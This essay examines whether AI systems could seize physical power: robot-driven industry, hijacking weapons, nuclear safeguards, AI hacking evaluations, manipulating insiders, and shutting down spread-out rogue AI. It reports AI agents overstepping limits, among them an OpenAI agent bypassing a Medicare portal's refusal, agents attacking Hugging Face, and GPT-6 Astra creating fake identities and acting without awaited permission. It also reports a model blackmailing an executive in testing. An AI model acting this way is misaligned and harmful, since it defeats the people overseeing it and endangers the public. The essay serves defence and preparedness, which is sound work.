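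The International Federation of Robotics counted about 4.7 million industrial robots in the world's factories in 2024, and nearly all of them repeat fixed movements in one place. The market-research firm Omdia estimated that about 13,000 humanoid robots were shipped worldwide in 2025. Few, if any, robots could maintain a power station without human help.

### How fast could robots multiply?

That could change quickly if robots could build more robots. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, a research group in Oxford, describe this prospect in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025). They expect AI to direct human workers at first, and robot factories to take over from those workers later. Binder's *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) estimates how fast the second stage might go.

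Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, assumes that AGI already exists and that robots under its control can do all the physical work. He uses US government tables that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others and what equipment it uses. From these he calculates the fastest rate at which the industries could all grow while supplying one another, if all their output went into further growth. Output would double about once a year, or in well under two years after allowing for construction time. Today's economy can't grow this fast, mainly because new factories need human workers, but in Binder's scenario factories also build the robots that staff them.

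The estimate doesn't rely on new inventions, and the cost of robots affects it little because they and their chips make up a small part of total output. A $30,000 robot that replaced $30-an-hour labour around the clock would pay for itself in six weeks. Binder also concludes that a country two years ahead in such a race could produce four times as much as its rival, while needing no workers to make weapons and ever fewer soldiers to use them.

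The start would be slower. If AGI arrived today, Binder expects electricity generation to take about four years to double, and robot production to rise from near zero to tens of millions within a few years. That schedule assumes that investors compete to fund robots and that many people work in the factories that build them. Machines at war with people would have neither the investment nor the workers. If they began with 10,000 capable robots and doubled the number every year, they would need about ten years to reach 10 million, while also protecting their factories from attack. Machines would therefore do much better to wait until people had finished building the robot economy.

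Rodney Brooks, a veteran roboticist, wrote in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* in September 2025 that it was "pure fantasy thinking" to expect humanoids to take over people's manual jobs at lower cost within decades. Companies such as Tesla and Figure were training robots mainly on videos of human hands. Video records movement but not touch or force, and people rely on both when they feel for an object in a bag they can't see into. Nobody had built a hand with jointed fingers that was strong and durable enough for real industrial work. Brooks sells wheeled warehouse robots, so he has a commercial reason to criticize humanoids, but the missing data and fragile hands are problems regardless of his motives.

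He also warns that walking robots are dangerous when they fall. A robot twice the size of today's small humanoids would have eight times the mass and need at least eight times the energy to keep its balance, and when it stumbles, much of that energy goes into its flailing metal legs. This danger could delay robots' entry into homes for years, but it would hardly limit the use of machines that don't have to be safe around people.

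Binder answers such doubts by arguing that robots need not look or work like people. Amputees have farmed and welded with simple two-pronged hooks, and operators have handled radioactive material by remote control since the 1940s, so skilled control can make up for crude hands. Factories could also redesign their work to suit machines. Brooks partly agrees, and expects "humanoids" 15 years from now to have wheels, simple grippers and as many as three arms.

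The two disagree mainly about how much work can go ahead without humanlike hands. Redesigning a new assembly line to do without them is fairly easy. Repairing an old power station after an attack is much harder, because the pipes are in awkward places and no two faults are alike. Binder's calculation also uses the production methods of 2017, which were designed around human hands. If robots can't do those jobs, industry has to rebuild much of its equipment first, and his yearly doubling starts later.

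### Could people fill the gap?

Binder argues that a few tasks robots can't do would hardly slow growth. If people still had to do one task in 20, output could rise 20-fold before the economy needed more workers, because those freed from the other 19 could switch to the remaining one. But in a war, people who do one essential task in 20 can halt the other 19 by refusing to do it.

The machines might force people to work for them. Nazi Germany ran much of its war economy on forced labour, and by August 1944 about 7.6 million foreign workers and prisoners of war made up roughly a quarter of its workforce. Many made weapons for a regime they hated. But Germany already had police, guards and control of the territory when it put them to work. Machines would need the same things first, so coercion could more easily help them after a victory than before it.

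Paying people is more promising. An AI with money could hire mechanics, truck drivers and whole companies through ordinary contracts, and most of them would never need to know who the customer was. This would work well for a workshop or a small drone factory. An industry the size of Ukraine's, with more than 500 drone makers and suppliers abroad, would be much harder to hide. Once people understood what they were building, governments could freeze the accounts and close the plants. After that, the machines would need workers who knowingly stayed with them, out of fear, for money or because they preferred the machines to their own government. The machines would also have to feed those workers and protect them from attack, as a human army must.

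## Could machines take control of human weapons?

Machines that could take over existing human armies would need far fewer robots, factories and workers of their own. An intruder can disable a weapon, give its operators false information, or command it to fire at targets the intruder has chosen.

The Stuxnet worm, the best-known cyberattack on physical equipment, damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz around 2010. It changed their speed while replaying normal readings on the operators' screens. Most experts believe the United States and Israel built it. The worm did send commands to the centrifuges, but damaging a machine requires much less control than using it.

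Commanding a weapon is hardest because every part has to keep working. Suppose that firing a missile takes a sensor, a radio link, a computer, a launcher and a power supply, and that an intruder has an independent 30% chance of gaining control of each. The intruder then has about an 83% chance (1 − 0.7⁵) of controlling at least one part, which is enough to disable the missile, but only about a 0.2% chance (0.3⁵) of controlling all five, which is necessary to fire it. The real gap is probably smaller, because one flaw may give access to several parts that share software, and because armies keep backups for parts that fail. But an intruder in command also has to keep control while people nearby try to cut the power.

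Disabling human weapons would stop people from using them, but it would not give the machines an army. The machines would still need some other way to overpower people.

### From rifles to robots

A computer intrusion cannot fire a rifle. The Small Arms Survey, a research project in Geneva, estimated that the world had about a billion firearms in 2017, including about 857 million held by civilians. Machines could still disrupt ammunition deliveries or send false coordinates to the crew of an old howitzer with no electronics.

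Modern aircraft, warships and missile batteries are more exposed. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the American government for Congress, reported in *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018) that military testers had found serious flaws in nearly all the weapon systems under development between 2012 and 2017. A two-person team got into one system within an hour and fully controlled it within a day. Another team made its own message appear on the operators' screens.

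The auditors thought such tests revealed only a fraction of the flaws. They did not name the weapons, so outsiders can't tell how many of them a tester could have fired. Most of these weapons need people to load, fuel and repair them, which limits what an intruder could do after the first shots.

Drones and robots are the most attractive targets, since software already does much of what a crew would do. The degree of control an attacker can gain varies, however. In 2009, American officials found that insurgents in Iraq had recorded unencrypted video from Predator drones, but the insurgents couldn't steer the aircraft. Ukraine has diverted some Russian Shahed drones by feeding them false satellite positions, though this is an imprecise way to direct a drone to a chosen building.

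Researchers have gained fuller control of commercial robots. In September 2025, the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a flaw in four-legged and humanoid robots made by the Chinese company Unitree. The flaw could give an attacker complete control of a robot, which could then infect others within wireless range. *Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots* (Robey et al., 2024) describes using deceptive wording to get three robots run by language models to carry out harmful tasks, without breaching their security.

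An infection that spread between humanoid robots would pose a limited threat for now, because these robots are still rare, carry no weapons and need frequent charging. Armed drones exist in the millions, but Ukraine's come from hundreds of manufacturers, so a single flaw is unlikely to give an attacker access to all of them. Standardizing a fleet would make it cheaper to maintain but also easier to take over. An intruder who controlled the manufacturer's software updates could reach every drone of the same type, including fully autonomous ones with no radio link to hijack.

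### Between a computer and a nuclear launch

Nuclear weapons have the strongest protection. Nuclear states keep the networks that carry launch orders separate from the internet, and some of the equipment is very old. Until 2019, one American system for sending orders to nuclear forces used eight-inch floppy disks.

Many American weapons also have coded locks, which prevent a nuclear detonation unless someone enters the right code. Under two-person rules, nobody can reach or launch a weapon alone. In an American missile launch centre, two officers have to turn their keys together, and normally two officers in a second centre have to do the same. Before turning their keys, the officers check the codes in the order against codes they keep in a locked safe.

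An intruder who controlled a computer in the launch centre would therefore still need valid codes and several people willing to act on them. But the protections differ between countries. British submarine crews, for example, don't need a code from London to fire their missiles. And the American two-person rule doesn't apply to the president, who can order a launch alone.

Isolating computers from outside networks can also fail to keep intruders out. The plant at Natanz was attacked even though it had no internet connection, and in 2008 malicious software from an infected memory stick spread through American military networks, including classified ones that were supposed to be isolated. Neither attack came close to launching a weapon.

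In *Cybersecurity of Nuclear Weapons Systems*, a report for the British think tank Chatham House, Unal and Lewis (2018) were more worried about the systems around the weapons, including communications between commanders and launch sites, satellite navigation, and the data that planners use for targeting. These are all part of command and control, which means the people, procedures and communications through which armed forces receive and carry out orders. These systems can also fail without an intruder. In October 2010, a hardware fault cut an American base's normal contact with 50 nuclear missiles for most of an hour.

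Early warning is probably the most dangerous weak point, because false information there could lead people to launch the weapons. On 9 November 1979, data from a training exercise appeared on American warning screens as a real Soviet attack, but officers checked other sensors and found no missiles. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged that a satellite warning of five American missiles was false. An intruder could create a false alarm deliberately and time it for a crisis. The two-person rule offers little protection if both people believe the same false data.

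James Acton, a physicist who works on nuclear policy, described a related danger in *Escalation through Entanglement* (2018). Some satellites and radars serve both nuclear and conventional forces. A country that finds an intruder in one of these systems may think a nuclear attack is coming, even if the intruder only wanted to spy or to win a conventional battle.

Deceiving people into a nuclear war would be easier for a machine than launching the missiles itself, but would give it much less control. People would still choose the targets, which might include the power stations and data centres the machine needed. This scenario is most plausible for a machine that doesn't expect to survive, or for one that causes an alarm by accident.

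### How well AI breaks into networks

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well AI models can hack simulated company networks. One of these, "The Last Ones", requires 32 steps, from exploring the network to controlling all of it, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, reports that Anthropic's model was the first to complete all 32 steps, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model.

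That network had no active defenders, and the model wasn't penalized for setting off alarms. Mythos Preview failed on "Cooling Tower", a network that includes the kind of computers that run industrial equipment, although it got stuck in the ordinary office part. A newer version succeeded a few weeks later, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. In February, AISI had estimated that the length of hacking tasks AI could complete was doubling every 4.7 months, compared with the 8 months it had estimated the previous November. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends, but the estimates for such capable models rest on only six tasks of eight hours or more.

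AISI then spent five months building a harder network, "Zero Energy", with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI predicted no model released in 2026 would solve it. Two models had solved it by 1 December.

| Simulated network | Model | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 |
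| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

Mathur explains in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that a twelfth GPT-6 Astra run ended early because of an unrelated fault. GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed 15.4 hours and $168 of computing, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Twelve successes in a row would be unlikely if the true success rate were below about 78%.

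The models also did original security research, forming hypotheses about the network, testing them and building their own tools. AISI had not seen this on its earlier networks. It matters for military targets because an attacker can't rely on published methods when much of what a weapon runs on is unusual and secret.

However, Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range, NCSC urges orgs to revisit* (2026) lists limits to this result. AISI had turned off the models' safeguards. The network had automated protection, but no human or AI was responding to the attack, and one of Windows' security features was off for technical reasons. A setup mistake also let the models reach protected internal systems without first breaking through the outer ones. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned that the result doesn't prove AI can reliably defeat any well-protected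 organisation or evade a capable security team.

GPT-6 Astra was the first model that OpenAI rated "Critical" for cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model qualifies if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a broad goal. In tests, Astra took over a computer through a hardened web browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account. OpenAI therefore restricted access to the model's most advanced hacking abilities.

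*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation by Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, reported less dramatic results. Astra consistently exploited serious flaws in a range of targets but did not succeed against fully hardened ones, though OpenAI and Irregular may mean different things by "hardened". Astra scored 52% for evading detection, almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%. The evasion score is more useful here, because a machine trying to command weapons would have to stay hidden long after it got in.

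### The Medicare portal and other intrusions

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent got into a statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. OpenAI was training its models to answer questions about health data and government spending. When the portal refused the agent's request for information, the agent found a way around the restriction and opened files that were not public, according to BOL News' *OpenAI AI agent gains unauthorized access to Australian health portal*. The portal held combined statistics, and neither OpenAI nor the government found evidence that the agent had seen patient records.

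OpenAI learned of the intrusion in August but told Australia only on 10 September, in a message to a general email inbox. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the government is also investigating why its own systems failed to detect the intrusion. OpenAI acknowledged that its models had taken actions the company did not intend. As in the attack on Hugging Face, the agent was trying to finish a task it had been given.

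In another case, Google's Gemini reportedly entered the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test in May. AISI disclosed that agents in one of its routine tests had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department were also "AI-assisted", but that term does not specify how much the AI did by itself.

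None of these targets resembles a weapon. The Medicare portal was on the public internet to publish statistics. A military network typically has no public entrance, and it is protected by dedicated encryption equipment and staff who look for intruders. An intruder can read files as soon as they get into a file store, but a weapon also has to be armed, aimed and supplied. The Medicare case is better evidence about motive, since it shows an agent treating a refusal as an obstacle. That behavior could matter on any network where an army gives agents access.

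*Synthetic APTs* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2026) tested how much separation between networks helps defend them. Claude Opus 4.6 attacked two simulated networks while another AI defended them. On an ordinary company network, the attackers won all 10 trials. On a network that firewalls divided into isolated segments, the defenders held out or reached a stalemate in all 10, although in one trial the attackers seized two machines after the defender had finished.

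The paper calls the second network "military", but it imitates a healthcare provider and a government agency and contains no weapons. Most of the researchers work for a company that sells AI security tools. Newer models are much better at attacking networks than those tested. Each trial lasted only about six hours. In the researchers' earlier tests, an unopposed attacker needed about 4 hours to take over the company network and about 48 to take over the divided one. Dividing a network may therefore only delay an attacker, which is much more valuable if somebody is watching.

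### Weapons that states might build themselves

If a government built a machine as a weapon, the machine might not need to break into an arsenal. In *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, Dubber and Lazar (2025) argue that states have good reasons to build the systems most able to escape control. They use "military AI cyber agent" to mean a fully autonomous program that plans and carries out cyberattacks.

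They compare an armed robot that goes out of control to an industrial accident, because it soon runs out of fuel or ammunition. A cyber agent is software, so it needs neither, and it can copy itself to computers in many countries. It might learn to copy itself because this helps it complete its mission, or its makers might build in the ability so that it survives enemy defences.

States want such weapons because the power to cut off an enemy's electricity, water or fuel is useful for coercion. A small country without nuclear weapons might also want a "cyber dead hand", which would retaliate automatically if an attack killed the country's leaders or cut them off. Fear of falling behind would push governments to deploy agents before testing them properly. If an agent then spread beyond its intended targets, its owners would have difficulty recovering it because they had designed it to be hard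 to find and remove.

Dubber and Lazar dispute the objection that autonomous agents are too fragile to work without supervision. They argue that computer networks are more orderly than physical battlefields, and that the simple worms WannaCry and NotPetya did over $14 billion of damage in 2017 without adapting. They also doubt that large AI models are too bulky to spread unnoticed, since thieves have copied hundreds of gigabytes from big companies without prompt detection. They expect a ban to fail because inspectors could hardly verify it and code leaks more easily than uranium.

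In 2025 they conceded that AI was still weak at deciding for itself how to carry out a whole operation. That looks outdated given AISI's latest results. They also conceded that running a large model across scattered, hijacked computers would be slow and unreliable, which is still an important limit.

The argument makes a stronger case for damage than for takeover. An escaped agent that kept attacking power stations would be out of human control, but it would only be following its orders, and it could black out a city without governing it. Governments also have a reason to limit such weapons, because they can harm the country that releases them. NotPetya, which Western governments blame on Russia, also hit Russian companies. But an enemy might find an agent's recall code, which is the same weakness Singer saw in a robot with an accessible off switch. Nor would a recall code help with a dead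 hand, which is meant for a situation in which nobody is left to use the code.

### Persuading, paying or threatening insiders

The barriers around the most dangerous weapons depend on people, so a machine might have more success manipulating those people than attacking computers. A single insider can give away important secrets. John Walker, an American naval officer who needed money, sold the Soviet Union the keys to encrypted naval messages for about 17 years, until his former wife reported him. The keys let the Soviets read messages but not fire weapons.

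Models have already tried to manipulate people in tests. In Anthropic's blackmail experiment, a model threatened an executive. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* describes independent tests in which Astra tried to attack the people who maintain widely used free software. This kind of supply-chain attack tampers with software that others will install. Astra created fake identities, and it sometimes asked for permission but went ahead without getting an answer. Because the attacks were simulated, they show what the model would try but not whether it would fool real people.

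AISI also found that Astra carried out such unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. OpenAI had called Astra its most aligned model. In OpenAI's own test, Astra never tried to break into the surrounding security systems, while GPT-5.6 Sol tried to in 56% of runs. The findings come from different tests, so they can both be true, but together they make OpenAI's general claim hard to accept.

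There is better evidence that AI can change people's minds. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025), which reports an experiment with nearly 77,000 British adults, found that additional training could make chatbots up to 51% more persuasive. The methods that made them more persuasive also made them less accurate. But the participants risked nothing by giving their opinions on political issues, whereas an officer who discloses a launch code risks prison.

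Recruiting insiders is also risky for the machine. If it approached 20 officers, and each had an independent one-in-five chance of reporting it, the chance that none of them did would be about 1%. It could reduce the risk by choosing people with debts or secrets, or by posing as a foreign intelligence service so that a report would lead investigators to the wrong culprit. A nuclear launch would usually require at least two people willing to act together, and most people open to a bribe would presumably still refuse to start a nuclear war.

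Impersonation is more likely to work because the victims think they are doing their jobs. In 2024 criminals used AI to fake the other participants in a video call with an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong, who then sent them about $25 million. A similar call might persuade a drone unit to fire on its own side. Nuclear crews check codes because a familiar voice or face isn't enough to prove an order is real. Other units could do the same, though they would act more slowly.

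### AI on the defenders' side

An AI that can break into a system can also help its owner find the flaws first. When AISI used AI models to look for weaknesses in its own research platform, one found a chain of five steps that would have let an ordinary user reach other people's work and data. The search cost less than £150, and AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed the flaw. OpenAI said Astra had found two previously unknown flaws during a test, and that the company was reporting them to the people who could fix them.

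Defenders have advantages. They can see the source code, test their systems for as long as they like and redesign whatever fails. Better AI also seems to help them during an attack. In Balassone and colleagues' trials on the company network, attackers took over an average of 4.6 machines when Opus 4.6 was defending and 9.8 when a much smaller model was. The attackers still won every trial. Some AI defenders also damaged their own side. One script meant to protect the network left a password where the attacker found it, and several defenders locked themselves out.

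Software flaws take much longer to fix in weapons than in websites. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* reports that the NCSC now wants organisations to deal with flaws within hours. Armed forces may have to test new software on a missile system for months, or wait until a ship returns to port. The NCSC advises disconnecting old systems that nobody can repair or monitor properly. A howitzer crew can go back to paper maps and voice orders, but a missile-defence radar is of little use unless it can send its data to someone.

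## Could people stop machines that had already spread?

People can quickly stop an AI system that runs only in its owner's data centres. In June 2026, the American government ordered Anthropic to cut foreign users off from its Claude Mythos and Fable models. Mondaq's *Kill Switches In Artificial Intelligence* reports that Anthropic couldn't tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everybody. But nobody had to search for those models, and they didn't resist. A system that had copied itself to computers outside its owner's control would be much harder to stop.

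### An opponent without an address

Destroying one data centre does little against an AI with copies in 30 countries. But *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that spreading out doesn't by itself put a system beyond control. People can still stop the whole system if they can shut down a part that the rest depends on, or if they can interrupt every part.

The search would be easier on some kinds of computer than on others. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) describes a good case, in which the system has reached only a few data centres that are easy to find. In the bad case, it runs on home computers or a botnet (a network of hijacked machines), and tracking down every copy may be practically impossible. The largest models are still too big for an ordinary laptop. But *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) points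 out that running a model takes less computing power than training it, so the sites that could run a rogue system are smaller, more numerous and less visible than those that could have produced it.

Deterrence, or preventing an attack by threatening punishment, is also harder against such an opponent. A nuclear-armed state has cities, people and leaders to lose, and its enemies know where they are. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025) warns that a rogue AI would have different motives from human enemies and might be impossible to deter. Losing one copy may matter little to a system if other copies can carry on with its goal, and some of the Hugging Face agents willingly risked their own runs. Threats also have little effect on a system that expects people to delete it anyway.

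### What it could still lose

In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) lists five kinds of infrastructure that a rogue AI would depend on: data centres, networks, power supplies, factories and robots. He thinks it could operate worldwide only with all five, but might survive in one region with just some of them.

Machines would need factories and power stations to replace people, and these can't be hidden the way software can. But people need the same power stations, so destroying them might harm people more than it harms the machines.

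A rogue AI could also lose the human helpers it had paid or deceived. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* suggests identity checks at cloud companies, online banks and freelance job sites, along with publicity campaigns urging people not to help. Criminals already get past such checks. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) notes that North Korea has stolen billions through hacking and cryptocurrency theft, and suggests that an AI could use similar methods to pay for copies of itself in scattered data centres. It warns that after one powerful system gets loose, "there may be no wrestling back control". Theft has limits, though, since North Korea hasn't used the money to take over another country.

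Gruetzemacher thinks good defences could deter a rogue AI by making it less certain that a takeover would succeed. The machine would have to plan ahead and weigh its chances, though it wouldn't need to fear punishment. Such deterrence would do little to stop agents like those that attacked Hugging Face, because they weren't planning a takeover.

### Why early shutdown is easier

Suppose a rogue system starts as one copy and doubles every day. After three days people have eight copies to find, and after 20 days about a million. If defenders then begin removing a share *c* of the copies each day, the number changes as follows:

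copies tomorrow = copies today × 2 × (1 − *c*)

If the number of copies doubled every day, defenders who removed 90% a day would clear a million copies in about nine days. If they removed only 40% a day, the number would still grow by 20% a day. A real system would spread more slowly as it ran out of suitable computers, but defenders would still have to remove copies faster than the system made them.

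People would also have to find inactive copies, which Gruetzemacher warns a rogue AI could leave on scattered devices. He therefore distinguishes containment, which stops the system from acting, from neutralisation, which removes the threat, and advises against relaxing containment before neutralisation is complete. In this example, one overlooked copy could become a million again in 20 days.

Colgan and colleagues arrange the possible responses as a ladder, ending with the costliest and least precise.

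| Response | Who would act | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| Detect and monitor the system | Developer or the company using it | The AI hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely |
| Disconnect it and cancel its credentials | Developer or cloud company | It has accounts that nobody knows about |
| Shut down the model | Developer | Copies run on computers the developer doesn't control |
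| Shut down the data centre | Data-centre operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised |
| Force network companies to disconnect it | Network companies | They miss a connection, or the legal powers prove unsuitable |
| Cut off grid electricity | Power company, grid operator or government | Backup power keeps it running, or it uses computers abroad |

Colgan and colleagues illustrate the problem with a mid-sized firm that adapts a licensed model for cyber operations and runs it in a rented data centre. The agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and power companies, and sends the firm false records so that nothing looks wrong. The model's developer can't switch it off. They conclude that American officials could not lawfully cut the power fast enough, even though the computers are in an identifiable building. In two recent cases, backup power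 also kept data centres running after they lost grid power.

Delay therefore matters mainly because the system can use the time to become harder to shut down. Shutting it down is fairly easy while a single willing owner controls every copy and nothing essential depends on the computers it runs on. It becomes hard once the system has unknown accounts, copies in other countries, or a presence on the computers that run hospitals and banks.

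Even if a shutdown is easy, someone has to order it. When an alert came before the Hugging Face attack, staff at OpenAI saw no need for a shutdown.

### Three last resorts

In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Michael Vermeer (2025), a scientist at the American policy research organisation RAND, examines what options might remain if early measures failed. He assumes that the AI has spread around the world, or soon will, and threatens a catastrophe. He considers only measures that the United States might take alone, at short notice and with global reach. He leaves out local measures, such as cutting power to particular data centres, as well as attempts to deter or persuade the AI.

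The most destructive option is a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse. The United States would explode nuclear weapons high above the earth, creating pulses that induce high voltages in wires on the ground. At the benchmark peak strength of 50,000 volts per metre, a one-centimetre antenna would pick up 500 volts, enough to destroy small components in many devices. But a windowless building with metal siding weakens the field about tenfold, reducing that to 50 volts. Data centres, the main targets, may be similarly shielded, so the pulse could leave them undamaged while knocking out the power grid around them.

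One explosion could affect more than a million square kilometres, but only about 100,000 would receive more than three-quarters of the peak strength. Vermeer estimates that covering the mainland United States at that level would take 50 to 100 explosions. To cover a tenth of the world's land, which is about 150 million square kilometres in total, would take:

(0.1 × 150,000,000) ÷ 100,000 = 150 explosions

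The explosions would also have to be spaced out so the atmosphere could recover between them. People could lose electricity, communications and the computers they needed to fight the AI. The AI might survive in shielded robots or restore itself from backups. Other nuclear powers might mistake the explosions for the start of a nuclear war and strike back. Nobody can measure the full effect on real electronics without setting off a nuclear electromagnetic pulse, so Vermeer doubts the option is viable.

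The second option is to shut down the internet to stop the AI from spreading further or coordinating its copies. One way is for the largest network companies to withdraw, at the same time, the routes that tell other networks where to send data. This would make most of the internet unreachable. But many of these companies are outside the United States, and a capable AI might build new routes through smaller networks.

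A second method targets the domain name system, which turns website names into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations run the 13 root servers at the top of the system, and nine of them have their headquarters in the United States. That makes them easier for the US government to reach than the network companies. But other computers keep copies of the root servers' data, so most lookups would keep working for about a day. The AI could also bypass the names and use the numerical addresses directly.

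Physically cutting connections would be more thorough but much slower. The world has more than 1,000 internet exchange points, where networks connect to each other, and more than 600 undersea cables in use or planned. Vermeer thinks that disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and some key groups of cables would disrupt most traffic. Satellites and private connections would still carry some.

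Any of these methods could disrupt payments, emergency services, traffic control and industrial plants. None would delete the AI, so copies already running could continue separately, and people would have to organise the search for them without the internet.

The third option is to send specialised AI against the rogue system, and Vermeer describes two versions. "Digital vermin", an idea he credits to his RAND colleague Edward Geist, would spread from computer to computer and use up processing power that the rogue AI needed. "Hunter/killer AI" would look for copies of the rogue AI and delete them. Both might be able to reach any computer the rogue AI had reached, unless it had secured that computer after getting in.

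The Welchia worm, released in 2003, is a crude precedent. It removed another worm, Blaster, from infected computers and tried to install the missing security update, but it generated so much traffic that it clogged networks itself.

AI tools built to hunt down a rogue AI would probably do less damage than a nuclear pulse or an internet shutdown, but they could also get out of control. A built-in off switch would help people remove them later, though the rogue AI might find and use it first. Tight human control might leave the tools too constrained to win, but giving them enough independence might create a second rogue AI. Their main advantage is that people could give them whole data centres to work with, while the rogue AI might have to use whatever computing power it could find. Vermeer considers such tools more likely to work than a pulse or a shutdown, though still highly speculative.

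Vermeer suggests combining the options, starting with AI tools, then shutting down the internet, and using a nuclear pulse only if everything else fails. These measures could easily interfere with each other, since hunter programs also need the internet to travel and a pulse could destroy the computers they run on. He concludes that governments should plan with other countries before a crisis and that preventing one is far more important than trying to end it. His analysis of a worldwide emergency is discouraging, but it doesn't apply to a rogue system in a few known buildings.

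### The Robot Insurgency exercise

RAND also asked people with government experience to role-play such an emergency. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four two-hour runs of the "Robot Insurgency" exercise, held over two months beginning in spring 2025. Participants played members of the National Security Council's Principals Committee, a group of the American president's senior security advisers, and a facilitator played the national security adviser.

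| Participants | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current or former senior officials ("principals") | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Current or former government staff | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 |
| Senior analysts from RAND or elsewhere | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Junior analysts from RAND or elsewhere | 2 | 4 | 9 | 0 |

The current officials came from the intelligence agencies and the departments of War, State, the Treasury and Commerce. Of the 50 participants, 33 were analysts, and only the fourth group consisted entirely of people who had worked in government.

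In the first turn, a cyberattack on self-driving cars, drones, robots, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is responsible. If it was China, participants considered the attack an act of war and wanted the United States to act quickly to prevent Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If it was terrorists, they wanted an international coalition that included China. If it was a rogue AI, they wanted China's immediate help in locking down networks, which they could hardly ask for while preparing to fight China.

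In the second turn, set a week later, participants learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack. The agents were spreading through computer systems worldwide and had begun taking over factories. They had no known motives and did not communicate. All four groups now wanted to strike back at the AI, and their suggestions ranged from isolating one data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. They also wanted to work with China, preferably through a private channel set up beforehand, and to deter other states from taking advantage of the crisis.

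The groups recognised that some measures would help no matter who was responsible, such as protecting essential infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised. But they didn't know which systems to disconnect first or how much harm disconnecting them would cause. They wanted backups for finance, food and health care. One group pointed out that the AI might also have compromised the phone and internet services needed to organise a response.

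Participants most clearly lacked a plan for identifying, tracking and shutting down compromised machines. Such a plan would have to involve the companies, including foreign ones, that make and run the machines. Some participants suggested building physical off switches into robots, while others worried about security and civil rights. They also disagreed about whether to ask the public to destroy dangerous machines, because people might smash equipment needed to end the crisis.

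A role-play can show what information and powers officials would look for and which plans they would find missing, but not whether the suggested responses would work. RAND wrote the attack into the story, so the exercise also can't show how likely a robot insurgency is. Many participants already had an interest in AI policy, and a less interested group might have taken longer to consider a rogue AI. The worry about identifying who is behind an attack, at least, seems realistic, since OpenAI took more than a week to link the Hugging Face break-in to its own agents.

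### Preparing before an escape

Governments and AI companies still haven't agreed on when a loss of control becomes an emergency, according to Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*. Detection depends mainly on the companies' own tests and monitoring. The report recommends agreed warning signs, regular drills and protected ways for employees to report problems. Agreed warning signs would matter most early on, when a shutdown would cause little disruption but the evidence is weakest.

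Gruetzemacher recommends different preparations for accidents and for deliberate resistance by an AI. For accidents, he wants automatic circuit breakers, similar to the rules that halt trading when share prices fall too fast. An AI that adapts to people's actions would require a planned series of increasingly strong measures, with officials authorising each step. The most extreme measure would shut down power and industry, despite catastrophic harm to the public. Reserves of food and medicine would reduce that harm and make leaders more willing to act. Circuit breakers would act faster than officials, but they could also give an attacker a way to shut down a hospital or a power grid.

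Lawmakers have started to consider emergency powers. ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* describes several American bills, including the AI Kill Switch Act of July 2026, which would require developers to slow, suspend or shut down systems that threaten catastrophic damage. In September, the Senate blocked an attempt to fast-track a separate emergency shutdown bill. Charlotte Wilson of the security company Check Point told ITPro that AI runs on a great many phones, laptops and networks, and that people would have to find all of it before they could shut it down.

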